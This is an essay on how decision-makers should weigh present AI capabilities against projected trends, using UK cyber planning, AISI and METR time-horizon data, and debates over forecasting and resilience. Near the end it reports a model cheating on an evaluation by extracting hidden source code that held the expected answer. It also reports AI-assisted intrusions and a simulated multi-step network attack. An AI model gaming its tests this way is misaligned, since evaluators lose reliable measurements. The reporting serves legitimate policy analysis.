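# Present AI Capabilities and Projected Trends as Guides for Decision-Makers Preparing for the Future

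## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change faster than most of the institutions that have to prepare for them. Governments, regulators and companies need to anticipate what AI will be able to do, and by when, but their advisers disagree about how to do this. Some think accurate knowledge of what systems do now is the best guide to what comes next, while others think decisions that take years to carry out need projections of where the technology is going. The disagreement is mostly about method, but it directly affects budgets and laws that decision-makers have to settle before they know how AI will develop.

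### A budget decision in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the UK government published its *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), which committed over £210 million of central funding to a new unit to protect public services from attacks and outages. The unit is due to have its basic functions by April 2027 and to work at scale by April 2029. Ministers conceded that an older target, for every government organisation to withstand known methods of attack by 2030, could not be met. They estimated that 28% of the government's technology was legacy equipment, which modern security measures often cannot protect.

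Ministers could know a good deal about how useful AI was to attackers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had by then tested more than 30 of the most advanced systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task that usually requires ten years of human experience. In simulated network attacks, which require a long chain of steps, success rates past the easiest stage were still low.

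*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts of research published before December 2025, found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their cyber operations. One developer had reported an attacker who used AI to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help, and it was still uncertain whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

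None of this establishes what tools attackers will have in April 2029, the date by which the plan calls for a response service that can handle several major incidents at once. How many incidents occur, and how fast they unfold, will depend partly on tools that did not exist when ministers approved the money. One clue is AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. If that pace held for the 39 months from January 2026 to April 2029, models would be able to complete tasks about 29 times as long. A month after the plan came out, AISI revised its internal estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, as it later disclosed in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At that pace, the tasks would be more than 300 times as long.

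### Accuracy and sufficiency

Decision-makers need to ask two questions about a careful account of present AI systems and an extrapolated trend. The first is which leads to more accurate expectations, which can be answered by comparing their predictions with what happens. The second is whether a source is sufficient for the decision at hand, which depends on the decision as much as on the source.

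Someone who expected AI progress to stop tomorrow would still want to replace legacy equipment. A ransomware attack in October 2023 took down most of the British Library's online systems, and more than two years later the UK government described the recovery as still under way. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the British economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion, with no attacker involved. Present knowledge is enough for this part of the plan, and a better forecast for 2029 would change it little.

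To size the response service, however, ministers need a number that even a perfect description of January 2026 might not include. A projection at least gives them one, though it may be off by a factor of ten, roughly the gap between AISI's two estimates.

Whether a projection of AI is reliable is a separate question from whether a decision needs one. A commitment that runs to 2029 rests on some belief about 2029, whether or not anyone writes it down, so a decision-maker may want a projection even if they think projections of AI are usually poor. A fairly good projection may also be of no use, because the same purchase would be best for every plausible value. Some doubts about a plan have little to do with either question. For example, Jamie MacColl, an analyst whose comments appear in RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), saw more urgency in government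 than before but was sceptical that the measures and the funding could make a difference.

### Six terms

*Capability* means what an AI system can do in a test under stated conditions. The conditions affect results more than newcomers expect. For its main set of cyber tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Without this limit, the models of spring 2026 succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its usual measure. In an earlier experiment, AISI left a model unchanged but improved its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and the model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points.

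A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. Hacking contests can serve as benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% in a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved none of the tasks in a contest for professionals. Both scores are accurate, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of the system's ability.

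A *time horizon* is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the system runs. Using a method from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on the whole set and worked out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On software tasks, the best systems that Bengio and colleagues reviewed had a horizon of just over two hours at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%.

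*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability into products, organisations and daily use, which usually happens after the capability is developed. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. According to outside data cited by AISI, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Because attackers don't need regulatory approval, a capability may reach a criminal group years before it reaches a hospital. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors also hesitate to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check their quality, a constraint that attackers do not share.

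*Lead time* is the time from the decision to prepare until the preparation works. It is 39 months for the British plan, counting to the date when the new unit should operate at scale. It can be longer. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years.

*Warning time* runs from the first evidence that persuades decision-makers until they need the preparation. Suppose that ministers would take automated attacks seriously only after an AI system had completed a whole simulated one. Within months of the plan, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so, completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, AISI reported. If downloadable models then caught up at the pace given above, ministers would have four to eight months'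 warning for a 39-month job. The example is crude because the simulated network was small and undefended and the model started with access to it, so the real need may come much later. AISI uses a related idea, the "adaptation buffer", which is the gap between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. Warning time starts later, because a tester may know of a capability for months before a minister believes it exists.

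Decision-makers lose little by waiting when warning time is longer than lead time. If it is shorter, they have to start preparing before persuasive evidence exists, so they must rely on some kind of projection.

### Three ways of forming an expectation

The most cautious way to help decision-makers prepare for the future is to describe the present. AISI said its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", and no description of the present is one. To form an expectation about 2029 from a description, readers must add an assumption, for instance that systems will stay much as they are, or that they will change slowly enough for people to notice and respond. The second assumption is more defensible, but it is still a claim about the world that could turn out false.

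*Trend projection* means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it forward. For time horizons the usual curve is exponential. If H₀ is the horizon today and D is the doubling time, the projected horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

Because the doubling time D is in the exponent, a small error in it becomes a large error in a long projection. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months is based on a small number of models, and leaving out any single one moves it to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 39 months, a doubling time of 5.0 months gives a multiple of about 220, while 4.1 months gives about 730. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Bengio and colleagues, using METR's software tasks, give a doubling time of about seven months over six years, whereas AISI, using only METR's results since late 2024, gets 4.2 months. AISI adds that its fitted curve is "not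 a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

A *first-principles estimate* starts from the intrinsic difficulty of a task and the resources available, without extending a measured curve. It can reveal a coming change in a trend that past measurements don't show. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and models are already trained on datasets approaching that size. Developers therefore cannot keep improving models just by adding more such text, and will have to turn to video, machine-generated data or something else. Similarly, computer chip factories take three to five years to build, so one begun in January 2026 will add nothing to supply before 2029.

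This method works less well for predicting which tasks AI will find difficult. The systems that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture, so a forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard people find them will put many in the wrong order. The same systems failed at long cyberattacks because they lost track of where they were and did not recover from simple errors. No one has a theory that predicts how many months or years it will take to fix this. In practice, forecasters also mix their methods. Many estimates of the electricity AI will need in 2030 start from resources and then apply a current growth rate.

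People who plan from present AI capabilities and people who plan from projections draw on the same evidence. A trend is a series of past measurements, and each point on AISI's curve described the present on the day of the test. A sceptic about forecasting can accept that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to early 2026, since that is a claim about the past in one test setting. The two groups disagree about how far to extend the trend beyond the last measurement. Everyone projects to some extent. An official who uses a test of an October model to judge what attackers have in January is projecting three months ahead.

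Both camps also have to infer real-world performance from test results. AISI states explicitly that its measurements do not show how these capabilities will perform against real systems with active defences, or how the pace of progress will change.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, they write, but "it takes time to collect and assess evidence about their societal effects". Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that are ineffective or harmful, and the executive summary adds that such measures can become entrenched. Waiting for conclusive evidence, however, may leave society vulnerable.

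The report traces the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information. Developers cannot always predict how a newly trained model will behave, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterward. Companies also know things about their training data and internal evaluations that they do not publish. Slow institutions make the dilemma worse, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. In their chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues apply the problem to forecasting, where policymakers can underestimate rapidly emerging capabilities or overreact to technical advances that may never find practical use. They conclude that governments need contingency plans for several possible futures. They do not say which of the two errors a government should prefer to risk, and the report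 makes no specific policy recommendations.

The dilemma is sharper for some harms than for others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, where the first clear observation may be the catastrophe itself. The paper defers other risks until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities, because the worry may prove unfounded. It expects that these risks can be foreseen in time, so long as safety research speeds up in parallel. This approach depends on having enough warning, so someone who expects little warning has reason to reject it.

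The dilemma does not by itself favour projecting AI trends over describing present capabilities. Projections are among the weaker kinds of evidence on which a government might act early. Ministers who replace legacy equipment, for example, act early on strong evidence.

### How the dispute took shape

The argument became political in 2024 over California's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harms that no AI system had yet caused. Opponents complained, in statements that Stephen Casper and colleagues later collected, that legislators were regulating speculation. Supporters replied that a law written after the catastrophe would come too late. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for rules that drew on an empirical analysis of the trajectory of AI systems, a phrase either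 side could cite in its support. Groups of academics called for evidence-based AI policy, and critics answered that a high enough standard of evidence amounts to a policy of delay. In April 2025, two works presented the rival worldviews within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology* is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect the effects to take decades. People behind both works contributed to the 2026 safety report. Kapoor belonged to its writing group, Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed it informally.

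## The case for starting from what systems do now

The simplest reason to start from the present is that people plan badly for a technology they have never seen at work. AI Digest, a project of the American charity Sage, publishes interactive demonstrations of current AI models for policymakers and the public. Its staff think reading papers and reports is no substitute for trying the systems. Its home page, *Interactive AI explainers*, presents examples of today's AI as a way to plan for what comes next, and lists Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the US Department of Energy among its readers.

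In its AI Village project, AI Digest gave four AI agents (models that can operate a computer on their own) a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. They raised $2,000. AI Digest later reported that more capable agents had raised less. Someone who had seen only a chart of rising capability would probably have guessed the opposite. Demonstrations are useful partly because they turn up results like this.

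However, AI Digest also relies on forecasts to choose what to demonstrate. Its staff cannot demonstrate every capability, so they first forecast which ones will matter most over the coming months and years, then study those and build the demonstrations. A minister who plans from the demonstrations is therefore also relying on the staff's forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the view more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and they think most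 of its benefits and risks come from its use, not its development. If they are right, governments can watch most of the important changes as they happen.

### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument against planning from forecasts is limited to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments using these estimates. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. A number alone does not provide that justification, so forecasters have to show how they arrived at it.

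One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events. Car insurers look at past accidents among similar drivers, their *reference class*. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Nothing like extinction through AI has ever happened, so forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the two main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) and whether people would lose control of it.

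A forecaster can also use a precise model of how the event would come about. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and can extend the relationship between impact energy and frequency to larger ones. With data from nuclear weapons tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable model for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but they must also guess how much computation the brain performs, and their method doesn't address loss of control.

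That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained and skilled in predicting world events, tried to persuade each other. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these last two figures differ by at least a factor of 100. Their comparison uses the high end of one group and the low end of the other. The medians differ by a factor of about eight, which is still too much disagreement for any insurer to set a premium.

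Track records help little in deciding whom to believe, because mistakes about rare events barely change a forecaster's average score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor ε, here 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. The floor affects only a fraction ε of her forecasts. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way to score forecasts, it worsens her score on those by about ε on average, so her average over all events is worse by about ε². If each makes N forecasts, chance shifts the gap between their averages by about √(0.1/N). Her mistake is detectable only when that shift is much smaller than ε², so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts.

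That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than a person could make, so the conclusion holds.

These errors matter because people multiply the probabilities by billions of lives. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is large enough to make stopping AI development look reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor think it unwise to base such a drastic policy on a number that nobody can check.

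A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that explicit probabilities at least let people see who predicts AI progress well. A commenter under the original essay made a stronger objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if that risk is so uncertain. Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But this is a claim about political legitimacy, which someone could reject while accepting everything they say about probability.

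The argument also doesn't apply to most forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept governments' use of forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because these milestones occur often enough to show who predicts them well. AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks are much closer to this kind of forecast than to a probability of extinction, since they rest on repeated measurements and can soon be checked against new models.

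Narayanan and Kapoor argue that milestone forecasts often give policymakers little useful information. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number, but the question was about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they do not think exam results show whether AI will replace workers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong. An accurate forecast of the technology may therefore not be enough for a government to know what to prepare for.

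### Which uncertainties can observation settle?

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected how imprecisely they had measured its path, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if, as with YR4, the true risk may be zero and further observation or research could show whether it is. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is mostly *stochastic*. It comes from the many ways events could unfold, and closer observation now would remove little of it.

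Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk, but not one that governments can ignore. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its estimated chance of hitting Earth was 2%, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want researchers to investigate whether the assumptions behind the misalignment scenarios hold for real systems. They would object to a government imposing severe restrictions as if researchers had already confirmed those assumptions.

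The asteroid comparison is less convincing on timing. Astronomers knew the date of the possible impact seven years ahead and could expect to learn long before then whether the asteroid would hit. Nobody knows when AI might become dangerous, and some of the evidence needed to settle the question may be unavailable until the systems exist. The risk also depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so part of the uncertainty is more like that about nuclear war.

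### What governments would measure

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They would fund more research on what happens after developers release a model. They point out that researchers know very little about how criminals and other hostile groups actually use AI. The AI Incident Database collects failures, but it draws them from news reports and so reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge every AI policy partly by how it affects the available evidence. One advantage of releasing models openly is that more people can study them, while keeping them closed may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

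In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, described what such monitoring might involve. They noted that governments had let facial recognition and deepfakes take them by surprise, although researchers had been working on the technologies behind current AI products for well over a decade. They expected later surprises to have visible origins too, since the most important future technologies "will emerge from the capabilities receiving research attention and seeing progress right now". This is probably the best short argument for using the present as a guide, though it is weaker when capabilities move quickly from research into use.

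Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a system, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. In 2018, the Gender Shades project found that commercial facial analysis systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, because developers keep changing their systems after release. If repeated measurements showed that AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

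Whittlestone and Clark saw that a government could easily build a measurement office whose results never reached decision-makers. They therefore suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a named group of officials with a specific need. They also intended the data to support projections. One of their questions for governments was which applications might be possible in two to five years. They cited scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it) as a sign that parts of AI progress are predictable.

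A government that measures what AI systems do now must still decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, Arora and Narayanan, addressed this question in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), published in the month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The paper argues that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address, because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. It recommends studying *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It does not say exactly which policies count as highly committal or how strong the evidence should be, which leaves it open to the criticism in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper and colleagues, 2025) that demands for evidence can delay regulation.

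Bommasani and colleagues thought much more powerful and risky models were likely "in the near future" and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests and reports of misuse after release. They also called for a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate responses. The conditions would work like triggers. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be able to run a large cyberattack could still agree in advance on what to do if one can. Governments already use rules of this kind in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

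Chatham House, a London policy institute, takes a stricter position. It recommends giving AI's failures more weight than its successes when judging whether the technology is ready for use, and warns governments against assuming that expected benefits are as certain as known harms. This is sensible advice for an official deciding whether to buy a system today, but it is less useful for long-term planning. Chatham House accepts that AI will someday succeed where it now struggles, but does not claim to know where or when, so a planner would have to revise the list of failures constantly.

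People who want much tougher policies also support measurement. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents and for whistleblower protections, though it concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for many of the same measures. The main difference is that *The Closing Window* proposes collecting the information so that governments know when to restrain AI, which they would have to do before the most dangerous systems exist.

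### Resilience

However good their monitoring, governments will miss some dangers, so Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks. They borrow a definition from Marchant and Stevens, for whom resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Governments act in advance, but they don't need to know which harm is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the measures into four categories:

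- *Broad societal resilience.* Governments would protect the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets. AI is only one of the shocks that societies face, so the work would be worth doing anyway.
- *Prerequisites for good defences and good policy.* These include research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government and wider public understanding of AI.
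- *Defences that help whatever AI becomes.* Examples are early-warning systems, incentives for software developers to use AI to find their own security flaws, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- *Measures that help if AI is a normal technology.* Governments would promote competition, including through open releases of models, make AI widely available for defence, and spread oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

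They call the policies in the first three categories "no regret" and hope that people with very different expectations about AI can agree on them. The label slightly overstates the case. A hospital's cyber defences are worth having in any future, but how much to spend on them still depends on how capable attackers become. Ministers faced the same problem when deciding how large the British response service should be.

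Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously on competition and open releases and be ready to change course. Changing course is harder with open releases than with, say, splitting up a regulator, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A decision to encourage open releases therefore relies on a belief about how dangerous later models will be, which present evidence can only partly support.

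### Extraordinary interventions

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the normal-technology view of jobs but not its view of risk. He concluded that AI is not normal because its abilities can surprise even its developers, and he thought this could justify rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

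Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. A law that required a licence for every powerful model would have the first two features even if a legislature passed it in the usual way. They do not rule out such interventions, but they want a stronger justification for each added feature.

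They also argue that it would be hard to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was only feasible because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. In their view, AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open models quickly catch up with closed ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to control open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They note that the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s but later backed down, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

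Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that resilience has worked before. For years, automated tools have been finding software flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download the tools. Defenders used them on their own systems, to which they had better access than attackers did. The transition caused some trouble, and for a time teenagers could take down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids. They would fund security testing there and screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly to guard against biological attacks.

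In this essay they also limit their argument about slow diffusion by not applying it to attackers. The electrification of factories is therefore a guide to how AI will affect jobs, but not to how soon criminals will use it. For misuse, they have to rely on defenders keeping up. They admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it requires legislators, agencies and local bodies to work together, while a restriction on AI companies may need only an executive order. So their case against extraordinary intervention is strongest where governments have built the defences.

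They make exceptions for milder measures. They think testing models before release could give defenders extra time if governments did it well, and restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Both measures make use of a few months' warning, and officials would have to judge in advance which capabilities to look for.

### What its holders predict

People who start from what systems do now can still expect AI to change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, and they describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. They present this future as a median outcome, give no probabilities,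 and leave military AI out of their analysis.

They also don't tell governments to wait for a disaster. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track." Most of that work, including the early-warning systems and the defences for hospitals, has to be done before the harm occurs.

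Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that there is time to do it depends on their own long-range prediction that AI will transform the economy over decades. They support the prediction with the history of earlier technologies and the slow adoption of AI in medicine and other high-stakes fields, which is better evidence than anyone has for a probability of extinction. But the prediction still relies on a reference class, and someone who thinks AI differs from electricity in important ways could object to it, just as Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the industrial revolution to estimate the risk of extinction.

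## The case for projecting ahead when decisions take years

The main argument for projections is that some preparations have to start before the developments they are meant for can be observed. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect governments to have decades to watch AI and adapt.

### When waiting works

Suppose a government needs a preparation to be working by a date T. If the lead time is L, it has to start by T − L. If the warning time is W, persuasive evidence arrives at T − W. Waiting for the evidence therefore works only if

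W ≥ L.

If the warning is shorter than the time a response takes, a government that waits for it will be late by the difference. With four to eight months' warning for the 39-month British cyber plan, ministers who waited would be 31 to 35 months late. The warning needs to be at least as long as the response, and longer if ministers spend months arguing over the evidence or waiting for the next budget.

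A government can sometimes shorten the lead time, for instance by hiring key staff early. If it can't, and the preparation wouldn't be useful in every future, it has to act on a belief about what AI will be able to do before anyone can demonstrate it. Delaying the decision also relies on a belief about future AI, because a three-year preparation that starts a year from now won't be ready for four years.

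### Mosca's rule for replacing encryption

Encryption experts have reasoned this way for more than a decade. Much of the encryption that protects banking and email depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could solve them. Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should replace this encryption before anyone builds such a machine, and even earlier if their data must stay secret for a long time.

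His rule uses three lengths of time. Data must stay secret for x years, moving to new encryption takes y years, and a machine that can break the old encryption is z years away. As Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, put it, an organisation should worry if

x + y > z.

An organisation that is replacing its encryption keeps sending messages under the old system until the migration ends. If the migration takes y years and each message must stay secret for x years, the last messages sent under the old system must stay secret until year x + y. A spy can record these messages and read them once a machine that can break the old encryption arrives, in year z. Suppose x is ten, y is five and z is twelve. The spy can then read messages from the last three years of the migration while they still need to be secret, so the organisation should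 have started three years ago.

If y alone is greater than z, the old encryption will still be in use when the machine arrives, and Mosca warned that there would be no quick fix. A rushed migration is expensive and creates new weaknesses. *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015) compares the machine to a universal lock pick that someone will soon invent, and most people would change their locks before the first break-in.

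Nobody can measure z, so anyone who applies the rule is already relying on a projection, which can change halfway through the work. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda declared an earlier article on the migration wrong because there isn't enough time if the deadline is 2029 instead of 2035. When z shrinks by six years, an organisation has six years less than it planned for, even if its work is on schedule.

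The x in the rule has a rough counterpart in preparing for AI. A hospital that buys a scanner in 2026 and keeps it for ten years needs it to withstand the attackers of 2036. However, encryption experts know what a large quantum computer would break and already have replacements, whereas governments preparing for AI are often unsure of both the threat and the remedy. Mosca's reasoning is most useful to governments when they can name a specific capability and a specific way to prepare for it.

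### Fitting a curve to the length of tasks

To estimate something like z for AI, many forecasters use METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 software and research tasks that take humans between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, although the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

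Kwa and colleagues then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). In practice, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

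The trend comes from a second fit, of log h against release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The fitted doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happened to be too easy would lengthen every model's horizon together. This helps with planning, because if all the horizons were ten times too long, the date for reaching any given length would slip by 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years.

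Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work. New employees often become productive after about a month, so an AI system with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. The central estimate for reaching this horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 pointed to 2027 or even late 2026, but it included only seven models. These ranges leave out what Kwa and colleagues considered the largest uncertainties, whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work. Their tasks were scored automatically, which is rare in real work.

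### When would a month-long task be within reach?

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new time horizon estimates for 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, but only 89 days measured from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as about four months, which falls between the two.

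Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated list, puts its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. A working month is 13.9 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8). The table gives the resulting dates. Its last column assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models.

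| Doubling time | One month at 50% success | Latest start for a six-month preparation | Latest start for a three-year preparation | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2026 | January 2024 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | November 2026 | May 2024 | February 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | August 2027 | February 2025 | May 2029 |

To be ready when AI can do month-long tasks half the time, a government that needs three years to prepare would have had to start before Opus 4.6 came out, whichever of the three trends holds. Starting late would still shorten the time it is unprotected. For a six-month preparation, the choice of trend moves the start date by 13 months, so a better estimate of the doubling time would be useful. The start date also depends on the success rate at which the danger begins. If AI becomes dangerous only when it can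 do these tasks 80% of the time, a three-year preparation that started in February 2026 would finish in time on the slowest trend.

The inputs come from different METR tables, and the January doubling times predate Opus 4.6. The example starts from Opus 4.6 because later models are harder to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on software economics that extends the same curves, follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how evaluators treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

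The trends also diverge more the further ahead they are projected. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects as far as a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6. The projected dates range from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread twice as wide as the one for a working month.

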